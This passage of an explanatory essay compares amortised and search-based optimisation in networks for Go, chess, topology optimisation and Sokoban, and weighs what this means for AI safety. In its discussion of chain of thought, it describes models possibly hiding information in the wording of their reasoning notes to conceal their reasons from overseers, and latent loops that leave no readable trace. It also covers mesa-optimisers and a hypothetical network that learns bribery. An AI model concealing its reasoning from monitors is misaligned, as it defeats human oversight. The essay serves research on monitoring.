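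The planner and the network would still respond differently to some changes. Suppose the map had a third route, with a reward of 10 on the second step. A planner that can read the map would value this route at 9 and take it. The network couldn't choose it, because it has outputs only for A and B. The network adapts to the kinds of change that training varied, while a planner adapts to any change that its model covers. Neither would cope with a flooded corridor that isn't on the map.

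### Go and chess without look-ahead

Nobody can write down the value of a chess position as two multiplications, so we can use board games to test whether training still turns search into a single step when the function is very complicated.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Before each move, a tree search used the network's suggestions to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network to predict which moves the search favoured and who won. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better answers to learn from, and this cycle ran for 40 days. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a summary of DeepMind's paper of the same name, puts the finished program, with search, at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. DeepMind rated the network without search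 at 3,055.

The network alone was close in strength to AlphaGo Fan, the version that had used search to beat the European champion in 2015 and was rated 3,144. But it was 2,130 points below the full program, which means it would win about one game in 200,000 against it, if the rating formula holds across so large a gap. Training had turned a great deal of search into a single step, but adding search still made the program much stronger.

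*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess program that plays without search. Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, first estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. A single copy of Stockfish would have taken about 24 years to produce these 15.3 billion estimates. A network of 270 million parameters then learned to predict them. The estimates are Q-values, so the network does for chess what the table did for the two routes.

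Memory can't explain how well the network played, because almost every game soon reaches positions that have never occurred before. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the team's puzzle test appeared in the training data, yet the network solved 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles, finding every move of each solution. It also reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess.

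The network runs once for each legal move, typically about 30 times, and the program then plays the move with the highest estimate, so choosing a move still takes more than one pass. The team also trained small networks that output a move directly in one pass. These solved 65.7% of a smaller set of puzzles, while small networks that estimated values solved 83.3%. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since the move networks had only one best move to learn from in each position, while the value networks had an estimate for every legal move.

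Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included two self-taught programs, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search. The ratings below come from that tournament, so they can be compared with each other but not with ratings earned against people.

| System | One pass per turn | One pass per legal move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
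| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | not entered | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

Adding search to the single pass gained both self-taught programs between 550 and 700 points. The network that learned from Stockfish finished about 400 points behind it. The team advises against reading too much into comparisons between systems, because they differed in their training and in what information they had about the game so far.

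The network fails in much the same ways as the route table. Its only input is the current position, so it can't detect when a move will draw the game by repeating a position for the third time. It can also fail to finish a game it is winning. When many moves win, Stockfish's estimates for them are all close to 100%, so the network may switch from one winning plan to another and never complete either. The team dealt with this by having Stockfish choose among the top moves once they all looked certain to win. The rating of 2895 therefore includes a little help from Stockfish's search in positions the network had already won.

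Single-pass chess has improved since. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, describes networks that outperform those of Ruoss and colleagues at a similar size while using less computation. One example position is a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break. The network found the only drawing move and correctly judged the position as a draw. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a later Leela network, and describes its policy network alone as grandmaster level. Using one forward pass per turn, BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100. This match alone doesn't establish grandmaster strength, because five games is a small sample and 2100 is well below grandmaster level.

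The best chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for the full Leela program. These ratings are on a computer-only scale, so subtracting 2895 from them would be meaningless.

### Structures in a single pass

The closest thing to single-pass engineering at scale is in topology optimisation, which decides where to put a limited amount of material so that a structure bends as little as possible. The software divides the available space into small cells and chooses a density ρ for each, from 0 for empty to 1 for solid. In the standard version it solves

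minimise *F* · *u*, subject to *K*(ρ)*u* = *F* and average ρ ≤ *V*

*F* is the set of loads, *u* is how far the structure moves under them, and *K* is its stiffness, which depends on where the material is. *V* is the volume fraction, the share of the space that material may fill. *F* · *u* is the compliance, which is low for a stiff structure. The usual method, SIMP, calculates how the structure bends, shifts material to where it lowers compliance most, and repeats, often hundreds of times.

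A network can replace the loop by taking in the loads, the supports and the volume fraction and returning the densities. A forward pass can take a few milliseconds on a graphics processor, while SIMP has to solve the equations for the whole structure in every round. The search still happens, but earlier, when the training examples are optimised. *Optimize Any Topology* assembled 2.2 million optimised structures for training.

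Some engineers who know the conventional methods have been skeptical of replacing iteration with a neural network. Woldseth, Aage and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of Artificial Neural Networks in Topology Optimisation*, reviewed attempts to do this and found "varying success". They criticized a strong faith in the "magic" of artificial intelligence, which they said led to misunderstandings about what the networks could do. They added that researchers had paid less attention to more modest uses, such as speeding up one computationally demanding part of the conventional loop.

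More recent work makes its failures easier to see. *TopoMamba* (2026) follows a now-common procedure, with 30,000 training examples, 1,800 test problems of the same kind and 1,000 of a different kind. It scores each layout by its compliance error, the percentage by which its compliance exceeds that of a SIMP design for the same problem. This is an amortisation gap, except that it can be negative because SIMP can miss the best design. *TopoMamba* reports both the mean and the median error, which matters because one layout that fails to connect a load to a support can have an enormous compliance and distort the mean.

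*Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (2026) describes a network that follows the requested volume fraction accurately between about 0.3 and 0.5, the range it trained on. It uses too much material when the requested fraction is below 0.3 and too little when it is above 0.5. Below 0.3, its structures are stiffer than the SIMP designs, so their compliance error is negative, but only because they exceed the material limit. Outside its training range, the network keeps producing the kind of structure it trained on, much as the robot kept choosing route A.

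*OAT3D* (2026) attempts the problem in three dimensions, for any shape and resolution. It uses a generative model, so producing one design may take more than one forward pass. On textbook cases that its training data didn't represent well, including a bridge and several standard beams, the average compliance error was 23.84%. Without adaptation, the model failed in a single attempt on 40.35% of 2,000 problems from NITO-3D, a separate collection with its own method of choosing loads and supports. With some adaptation to that collection, followed by only five steps of conventional optimisation on each design, the median error fell to 0.89%.

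An engineer would probably be happy with that last result, but it came from a hybrid in which a network makes the first guess and a solver completes the solution. On their own, the networks are fast and often good within the range of their training, but unreliable not far outside it. This is a reason to doubt that present methods could produce a general single-pass engineer. It doesn't show that such an engineer would need to plan, because a network could also improve by covering a wider range of problems.

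These networks also show that amortising a search doesn't by itself make behaviour consequentialist. Low compliance is what makes a layout correct, just as meeting the specification makes the bridge network's design correct. The chess networks learn to predict the chance of a win many moves away, so their moves do steer the game towards a later outcome. The methods are nearly the same, and the difference comes from what the training target measures.

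### Millidge on safety

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization* argues that direct and amortised systems call for different kinds of caution. Given enough computing power, a direct optimiser can find actions unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on whether its reward function is right. How well its network generalises limits what an amortised system can do. Its makers can shape its behaviour through the training data as well as the reward, and more computing power mostly makes it fit those data better. If dangerous answers are rare in the data, a better fit should make them rarer in the output. Millidge also thinks amortised systems are much less likely to gain abilities suddenly, and calls them "likely much safer overall". He expects general AI to be a hybrid that is mostly amortised.

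The topology networks are consistent with this, since their designs stay close to the training data even when the request doesn't. Ruoss and colleagues also point out that their method needs a strong teacher to imitate and is unlikely to produce a player much better than that teacher.

AlphaGo Zero got past the ceiling because its search kept finding better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so the training data kept improving without human examples. An engineering network trained in the same way would learn whatever its search discovered, including designs no person would have thought of. If the search scored designs by how much money they would make over ten years, the network would learn to output designs that make money over ten years, even though it would do no searching when it answered. If bribing inspectors raised the score, its outputs might include some bribery too.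 The safety of an amortised system therefore depends on which search produced its training data and what that search was optimising.

Other objections came up under *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, another writer's summary of the essay. That writer prefers to think of the two kinds of system as ends of a spectrum. One reader pointed to MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans using a learned model and behaves very much like a direct optimiser despite being made of amortised parts. Another noted that a system could learn a direct optimisation algorithm from data, in which case the distinction would offer no protection. The summary's writer also observed that an amortised policy may behave like a direct optimiser on familiar problems but diverge from it arbitrarily far on others. This weakens the case for safety a little, because a system that departs from its original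 objective can still be harmful.

Millidge allowed that training might create a direct optimiser inside an amortised network. He thought a fixed-length forward pass makes a powerful one hard to build, but said he was quite uncertain about this.

The part of Millidge's argument most relevant to a single-pass engineer is a footnote about a suggestion to ask a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. He argues that this can't work even in theory, because no such textbook is in the training data. A well-trained model would write what people today imagine such a textbook might say, and it could give the true solution only by generalising "wrongly" and happening to be right.

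The same reasoning would apply to a request for a machine that no engineer knows how to build. Staying close to its training data makes a network safer but also less likely to solve the problem. It may still succeed if the new problem follows a pattern already present in the old ones, as new pairs of route lengths did for the robot. Anyone who uses Millidge's argument to call the single-pass engineer safe must therefore assume that unsolved engineering problems follow patterns present in the solved ones.

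## What one pass can compute and what repeated passes add

A network's training data and number of layers both limit which problems it can solve. In some calculations, each step needs the result of the one before, and the number of layers limits how many such steps the network can perform in a single pass.

Many people can share the work of adding a thousand numbers. Five hundred people each add one pair, half of them then add the results in pairs, and after ten rounds the total is ready. Repeated squaring is harder to share. It involves squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some large fixed number, and doing the same to the result. If the factors of the fixed number are unknown, nobody knows how to reach the thousandth result without going through the 999 before it, so extra people don't help. In a forward pass, each layer does an enormous number of calculations at once,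 like the people adding pairs, but it can use only what earlier layers have finished.

Computer scientists measure this with circuits. A circuit is a diagram of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, with wires that carry each result to the operations that use it. Its depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, apply the measure to neural networks. (This is the Rohin Shah of the 2021 discussions.) They define the depth of a network that computes a function *f* as

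depth(*f*) = min<sub>*C*</sub> max<sub>*P*</sub> length(*P*)

where *C* ranges over all circuits of reasonable size that compute *f*, and *P* over the paths through *C*. Nobody can check every circuit, so in practice they take the obvious one, count its longest path and treat the result as an upper bound.

For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 language models, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. The bound is 11,662 steps at the maximum length, and doubling the text adds only 20. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, it is 4,490. The largest model's 11,662 steps would be plenty for adding a list of numbers, but dividing them among 300 rounds of SIMP would leave only about 39 for each solution of the structure's equations.

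Depth has also grown slowly. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that a very similar measure closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has risen little in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist saying that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. If the company's own statement is right, little of the improvement since GPT-4 can have come from longer calculations inside a pass.

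### Problems that outgrow a fixed depth

A fixed number of steps is a problem only if harder cases need more steps. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) worked out what this means for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They assumed a fixed number of layers and limited precision, with each number inside the network having only about log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens. For the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read, log<sub>2</sub> *n* is 11, and real networks typically store numbers in 16 or 32 bits, so the precision assumption is fairly realistic.

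They proved that a circuit from the class TC<sup>0</sup> can compute anything such a transformer can. A TC<sup>0</sup> circuit has the same depth however long the input gets, and its number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its gates can count how many of their inputs are on and compare the count with a threshold.

If standard conjectures hold, many familiar problems lie outside this class. They include deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, deciding whether some sequence of actions leads from a given start to a given goal (the general planning problem), and solving a system of linear equations, as SIMP does in every round. The conjectures are very widely believed, but nobody has even proved that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

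Merrill and Sabharwal point out two limits to this result. It covers only exact solutions, whereas an engineer who wants to know how far a beam will sag is usually content with an answer to within 1%. (For some problems, good approximations are provably hard too.) It also applies only above some input size, which the theorem doesn't specify. The result is therefore consistent with networks that play strong chess in a single pass, since a chessboard always has 64 squares. The theorem rules out a fixed-depth network that solves a whole family of such problems at every size.

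Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest why developers don't simply build networks that take more steps in sequence. Transformers are practical to train at a huge scale because they can do so much of their work in parallel, and any design with the same advantage would probably have a similar limit. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff.

### A table for every case

Both definitions of depth limit the circuit's size, because otherwise a shallow circuit could store an answer for every possible input. Sheffield and colleagues allow at most 10<sup>26</sup> gates, and a table of answers would quickly exceed that limit as inputs get longer.

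Suppose a square plate is divided into cells, each of which either carries a load or doesn't, and a table stores the best layout of material for every combination. Each added cell doubles the number of entries. With 5 × 5 cells the table has 2<sup>25</sup> entries, about 34 million, and fits on a laptop. With 9 × 9 cells it has about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is still within the limit at one gate per entry. With 10 × 10 cells it has about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, more than ten thousand times the limit.

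Predicting how far the centre of the same plate will sag is easier when the plate's layout is fixed. The effects of small loads add up, so a network can store 100 numbers, one for each cell, and add those for the cells that carry a load. A single layer can do this for all 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of loads. But the best layout for two loads isn't the sum of the best layouts for each, so this method doesn't work for choosing the layout.

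In an online exchange about whether language models are limited in principle, one participant argued that a large enough network could run the algorithms that people run, or approximate any set of inputs and outputs, in a single forward pass. The participant conceded that no network will check every proof of up to 10<sup>100</sup> steps for a conjecture, but said that ordinary computers can't either and that a system can be generally capable without doing so.

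The reply is correct for any algorithm with a known limit on its running time. However, a network can be "large enough" in two ways. It can be deep enough to give every step of the algorithm its own layers, in which case it contains a planner if the algorithm was one. Or it can be wide enough to store the answers, in which case it contains no planning but soon becomes too big to build. So we learn very little about whether a network plans from the fact that one pass could do the job in principle. It would help to know which problems have solutions that are both compact and shallow.

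### Three classes of planning problem

In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) study which classic AI planning problems these networks can solve. Their networks take in a set of objects, the relations between them and a goal, and return the next action. Such a policy runs once per action, so each run needs to work out only the first move of a plan.

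Two quantities describe how big the network must be: depth, the number of layers, and breadth, the largest number of objects the network considers jointly. For 50 objects, a network of breadth 2 keeps 2,500 records, one for every pair, and a network of breadth 5 would need more than 300 million.

In Gripper, a robot carries balls between rooms. To deliver one ball to a room, it has to go to the ball, pick it up, go to the room and let go. The robot can move directly between any two rooms, so this chain stays the same length however many rooms and balls there are. The policy's depth and breadth are both constant.

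In Blocks World, a robot hand moves blocks that stand in stacks. Suppose the goal is to clear block A, which means having nothing on top of it. If B is on A, then B must be clear before the hand can lift it, and if C is on B, then C must be clear first. Reasoning backwards from the goal takes one step for each block in the stack, so the depth grows with the number of blocks. The breadth stays constant because there is very little to keep track of. For example, after clearing B, the robot has to empty its hand without putting anything back on B.

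Sokoban is a puzzle in which a warehouse worker pushes boxes to marked places but can't pull them. When several boxes block the way, no simple rule gives the order in which to move them, because moving one may trap another. The number of conditions to track grows with the number of boxes, and so do the depth and breadth the network needs. Mao and colleagues conclude that a network of fixed size probably can't solve Sokoban in general.

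They also trained networks on small problems and tested them on larger ones. In Assembly3, the task most like engineering, the network must choose three parts of different types, where the first must fit the second and the second must fit the third. A good first choice therefore depends on the third part, two choices later. In Logistics, the network must route a truck between cities. The table gives the share of problems solved.

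| Task and network | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3, 1 layer | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly3, 2 layers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics, 3 layers | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics, layers increase with the number of cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For Assembly3, adding one layer let a network solve problems five times as large as any in training, where it had failed before. For Logistics, no fixed number of layers was enough. The successful network applied the same layer repeatedly, growing from 3 layers for 10 cities to 11 for 50, so it wasn't a fixed single pass. In Blocks World, a 3-layer network always reached the goal, but with 50 blocks it took 15.7 moves on average, compared with 3.5 for a network whose depth grew. A shallow policy can reach the goal by putting blocks on the table more or less at random.

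Mao and colleagues derive their depths by constructing a network that works, so a shallower one may exist. One does exist for Blocks World if the input specifies which blocks are anywhere above which others, instead of only which rest directly on which. A network can then find the top of the stack in a fixed number of steps by looking for the block that is above A and has nothing on it. The amount of serial work a problem takes therefore depends partly on how it is described.

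A long plan does not always require a deep network. When a goal splits into subgoals that the robot can complete one after another, the required depth grows with the number of levels of subgoals. If every goal splits in two, a plan of about 1,000 actions has only ten levels. A policy could therefore start a very long plan correctly after a short calculation.

Engineering seems to contain problems of all three kinds. Sizing one beam for a known load resembles Gripper. Tracing a fault back through a chain of components resembles Blocks World. Fitting pipes, cables and pumps into a crowded engine bay resembles Sokoban, because each part takes up space that the others need. Mao and colleagues name free space as one of the constraints that may rule out a small policy. A general single-pass engineer would have to handle the engine bay too, or at least find decent layouts, if not the best ones.

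### Search in parallel

A network with few layers may still search. Mao and colleagues give two ways of building a policy for Blocks World. The first implements backward search in the network's layers. Each layer computes a further set of subgoals, so the network considers alternatives. The second uses a rule that picks the right subgoal from the current state, so there are no alternatives to compare. Both return correct actions, and the network with the rule is smaller. So the fact that a network solves such a problem in one pass doesn't show whether it searches or applies a rule.

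A network's depth limits how many steps it can compute in sequence, but the network can still compare a great many options at once. Suppose a chess position always offers 30 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead produces 810,000 positions. A network wide enough to score them all together could find the best line in about 20 further steps, since choosing the best of 30 options takes five rounds of pairwise comparison, repeated for each of the four moves. Looking ten moves ahead would produce about 600 trillion positions, so width limits exhaustive look-ahead long before depth does.

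Good chess programs avoid most of that work by abandoning a line once an earlier result shows that it is pointless. But this makes each step depend on the one before it, and a single pass is most limited in how many steps it can run in sequence. Any search inside a pass is therefore likely to be short and broad, or to rely heavily on learned hints about where to look.

### Writing the steps down

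A language model can get around the limit by writing. Within one pass of a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Later passes can use some of what earlier passes computed, but only at the same layer or a later one. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as a token, which the next pass processes from the first layer on. A 10,000-token answer from the largest Gemma 3 model could link up to 10,000 × 11,662 steps, or about 117 million. The network would need to be 10,000 times as deep to do the same in a single pass.

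*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* steps can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. Roughly, each token can record the output of one gate. If the number of tokens can grow as a power of the problem's length, the transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The paper holds precision constant, which makes a single pass even weaker, in theory too weak to take a majority vote among *n* bits for every *n*.

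A few words of reasoning aren't enough for this. Li and colleagues show that a chain whose length grows only as log *n*, where *n* is the length of the problem in tokens, adds nothing in their setting. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise finds that such a chain adds little, while one that grows in proportion to *n* adds much more. For a problem of 1,000 tokens, the first chain would have about ten steps and the second about a thousand. Even very long chains have limits, because planning in its general form is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe its worst cases take exponential time on any machine.

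Li and colleagues also tested the theory on small transformers. The tasks included tracking where a few objects end up after a series of rearrangements, repeated squaring, and working out the output of a circuit. Without written steps, the networks needed many layers or failed completely, but with written steps they succeeded once they had more than a small minimum number of layers. The comparison task was modular addition, which parallelises well and which a shallow network can do without written steps.

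### Combining two facts in one pass

Circuit depth limits how much a pass can compute, but trained models may compute far less than that limit allows. Two-step questions are a simple test. Suppose a model learns from one training document that Ada's doctor is Boris and from another that Boris was born in Oslo. To say where Ada's doctor was born, it has to identify Boris and then recall his birthplace. If it must answer immediately, it has to do both steps before it writes anything.

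*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments of this type on models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. When both facts were invented, so that the models couldn't have seen the combined answer before, they failed to combine the two facts without writing out the intermediate step. They could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, a model might learn only that Boris was born in Oslo and have to name the country.

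A plausible explanation for this failure is that a well-known fact is available at many points in the network, while a newly learned one may sit in layers that the pass has already gone through by the time it is needed. A shortage of layers doesn't explain the failure, since both kinds of question take two look-ups. These models are from 2024 and are a poor guide to the best models of 2026, but the failure still matters for the single-pass engineer, whose hardest problems would involve combining things it had learned separately.

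Someone in an online discussion proposed a more direct test of serial work. A model would follow a list of instructions, such as "start with 5, add 2, multiply by 3, square the result", and write down the value after each one. The tester would then put an error into the written values and train the model to give the right final answer anyway, gradually increasing the number of steps it must do without help. The proposer expected transformers to fail beyond some number of steps, probably smaller than their number of layers. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one token to the next, should have no such limit. This fits Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, in which a recurrent network's depth grows in proportion to the length of the text, while a transformer's grows only with the logarithm of that length.

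### Where the planning would happen

The same discussion, most of it from before reasoning models were common, was about whether an AI could automate research while its single passes stayed weak. One participant thought it unlikely but plausible, with a probability of about 15%, that language-model agents would make human researchers obsolete even though no single pass could do any serious consequentialist reasoning. The agents would do that reasoning in text.

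Another expected the probability to be much higher than 15%, and compared such an agent to a person whose conscious thinking is nearly all inner speech. That person might be an excellent researcher but a terrible schemer if they had to scheme without inner speech. A later comment cited o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as significant evidence for this view.

A third participant said that a system which could automate all research but couldn't reason about consequences wasn't a coherent idea. The person who had given the 15% basically agreed, because the agent as a whole would reason about consequences very well even though its individual passes would not. The remaining disagreement was about computing power. The sceptic expected written reasoning to need so much of it that a new architecture would reach general intelligence first, but admitted that this was a hunch, based partly on the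 failures of early agents such as AutoGPT. The hunch has held up poorly so far, as the most capable systems of 2026 rely on long written reasoning.

No calculation supports either estimate, and the 15% is the probability that AI automates research and that its individual passes are still weak when it does. If both happen, the text it generates is the place to look for planning. The network would probably be a poor engineer on unfamiliar problems if it had to answer in one pass. If it succeeded anyway, the explanation would have to be either a search that fits inside the pass or patterns that make search unnecessary.

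Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* treats chain of thought as a very basic form of direct optimisation, and says the purpose of giving a model a scratchpad is to pass notes from one pass to the next. A developer who tested only single passes would miss the search that happens across linked passes.

Earlier passes could also hide information in the wording of the notes for later passes to use. One participant in the discussion thought training would probably encourage this, since a model might sometimes score better by concealing its reasons. Another suggested having a second model paraphrase everything except the last 20 words or so. If the first model then did much worse than expected, its original wording probably contained hidden information.

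Some experimental models feed their final internal state back into the first layer instead of writing out intermediate words, so a long calculation leaves no readable trace. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that further scaling of ordinary transformers would increase depth slowly, while designs like these could increase it enormously. A model that looped this way before replying might appear to have answered in one pass, but it would not have the depth limit that makes a long search unlikely in a true single pass.

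Diffusion models, which revise a whole text over many passes, are an intermediate case. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the depth of one such model at up to 608,016 steps if people can't interpret the drafts between passes and 23,571 if they can, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. The diffusion model does the same calculation either way, so its capacity for planning is also the same. The readability of the drafts determines whether people could find a plan by reading them or would have to look for it in the network's internal states.

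## Planning found inside trained networks

A network that gives good answers in a single step may have learned the answers, or it may have learned to search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the usual terms for the second possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training process the base optimiser because it searches for network settings that perform well. Most trained networks don't optimise anything themselves. For example, training gives a photograph-labelling network its low error rate, and the network doesn't search when it labels a new photograph.

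A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues ask when training would produce one. They warn that its objective might differ from the one its makers used in training, so safety properties of the training process might not carry over to the network. Researchers have since looked for planning inside networks that solve puzzles or play chess, and in a few language models.

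### Reading a plan and changing it

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, simple model that a researcher trains to predict some fact from those numbers, such as which way a box will move ten steps from now. The probe has a list of weights for each possible answer. To score the answer "up", it multiplies each activation in the list *h* by the matching weight in the list *w* and adds the results, which is written *w* · *h*. It predicts the answer with the highest score.

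The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might compute the plan itself from information about the board. As a check, researchers can train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Any accuracy it reaches there doesn't come from what the network has learned.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. A car's fuel gauge predicts when the car will stop, but pushing the needle up won't keep it running. So the second tool is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too. The smallest edit that raises the probe's score to a chosen value α is

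*h*′ = *h* + max(0, α − *w* · *h*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. If the edit makes the probe predict "up" and the box then moves up, the activations were doing more than the fuel gauge does. Researchers also use two blunter interventions. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from a run on a slightly different input, and ablation sets them to zero or removes a connection between parts of the network.

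*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) counts a network as representing a plan only if a simple probe can read its future actions from its activations and editing those activations changes the actions to match. Its definition of search is stricter, requiring the network to produce several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the best. Under these definitions, a network that builds one route and follows it has a plan but hasn't searched.

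### A plan fifty steps long

Sokoban is a good place to look for planning because one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A fixed network probably can't solve Sokoban at every size, but that result doesn't rule out success in these experiments, where the levels are 10 × 10 grids with four boxes.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of 1.29 million parameters to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. It received a picture of the level and a reward: 10 points for finishing, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step. The network is recurrent and runs its three layers three times before each action.

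A probe predicted the directions of at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. The median level in the training set takes 30 steps to solve, so a 50-step plan will often cover the rest of the level.

When the team edited the network's plan to redirect a box, the box went the chosen way in 49.3% of cases. Some edits failed because they called for a push that would have jammed the box against a wall. The team therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%. Edits to the planned route of the agent, the figure that pushes the boxes, worked in only 20.7% of cases by the same lenient count, so the plan for the boxes evidently matters more.

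The plan also improves when the network has more time to compute before acting. When the team showed it the opening picture six times before letting it move, it solved 4.7 percentage points more levels. Without this extra time, it tended to push the first box onto a target too early and block the others. The benefit was larger on levels with long solutions.

The network sometimes gets extra time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its planned route grew by about 2.0 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.4 at other times. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The team also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these stood still instead of walking around. Most of the circles therefore seem to give the network time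 to plan, though some are probably accidents.

### How the network builds a route

A probe can find a plan without revealing how the network made it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the planning procedure from the network's weights.

The network's internal state consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out like the level itself. The team found that 59 of them store routes. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, a high value on a square means that a box reaching that square will be pushed to the right. The rules for updating the channels are small tables of weights called kernels, which the network applies in the same way at every square. The procedure runs roughly like this:

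1. **Start.** The first kernels detect the boxes, the targets and the agent, and mark a square or two of possible route beside each.
2. **Extend.** Other kernels lengthen these fragments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue.
3. **Stop.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which keep a route from running through them. Targets and boxes also stop a route from overshooting.
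4. **Backtrack.** The kernels that extend a route also pass negative values back along it. A dead end therefore erases the last part of the route, and a different branch can grow.
5. **Choose.** When two routes need a box to leave the same square in different directions, each direction suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.
6. **Act.** The network copies the plan for the boxes into channels for the agent, and picks out the agent's next move.

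The team tested several of these steps by intervening in the network. In one level with a dead end, they forced the values at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. In a level with two equally good routes, they cut the connections that let the directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. They also strengthened the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, and the network's core then solved a 40 × 40 level, 16 times the area of any level in its training. The last result is persuasive because it is hard to see how the team would have known which weights to change if their account of the procedure were mistaken.

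The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. The team found no representation of the value of each plan, and the levels that needed more thinking time weren't the ones that made a standard search program do more work. The later findings count against that conclusion, because the network can have two partial routes active at once, drop one of them, and abandon a dead end. Unlike a textbook search, which would finish its candidate plans and compare their scores, the network compares the strengths of two directions at one square while the routes are still growing.

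Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the network as proof that there are mesa-optimisers which act in an environment. They argue that the values in the route channels work somewhat like Q-values, since targets spread positive values along a route and obstacles spread negative ones. These values differ from the training reward, because training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each step but the channels don't record route length. The network still usually takes the shorter of two routes, because the shorter one connects first. The team used this dependence on which route connects first to make the network take the longer one.

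Calling the network a mesa-optimiser seems fair if the term requires only a search and an objective that isn't identical to the reward. But the objective is very limited. The targets are visible in the input image, the plan ends when the boxes reach them, and nothing in the published account suggests a preference about anything outside the level. The network can also perform very badly within a level. In one, it repeatedly pushes a box onto a target, removes it and puts another there until the game ends.

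### Which parts need recurrence

The recurrent network can mark the boxes and walls, and read out the next move from a finished plan, without repeating its layers. It has to repeat them to extend a route, because each run through the layers adds only a few squares. A network without recurrence could extend routes the same way if it had enough layers, each with its own copy of the kernels. The recurrent network performs nine layers of sequential computation before every action, so in principle a nine-layer network without recurrence could build the same short routes in one pass.

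For long routes and dead ends, the network needs its memory to carry an unfinished plan from one action to the next. In one example with two equally good routes, both were visible before the first action, but the network did not settle on one until it was preparing the second. When researchers erased what the 59 route channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%.

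Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a baseline network without recurrence, which is the closest thing in the Sokoban work to the single-pass engineer. It is a ResNet, a standard design in which each layer adds its result to what earlier layers produced. It has no memory, so it must work out any plan from scratch before every action.

A probe could predict the ResNet's box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The plan improved from layer to layer within a pass, but not as the game went on. Probes that read all the layers did much better than probes that read only one, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. The ResNet solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, while the recurrent network solved 76.6% with less than half as many parameters.

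A single pass can therefore hold information about actions far in the future. It is less certain whether the ResNet uses that information. The paper describes the ResNet's plan as causal, but for this network it reports only prediction results and no edits to the activations. The 2025 account of kernels and backtracking covers only recurrent networks. The ResNet might build its routes in the same way, or it might have learned enough about typical levels to fill in most of a route without comparing alternatives.

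### Look-ahead in one pass of a chess network

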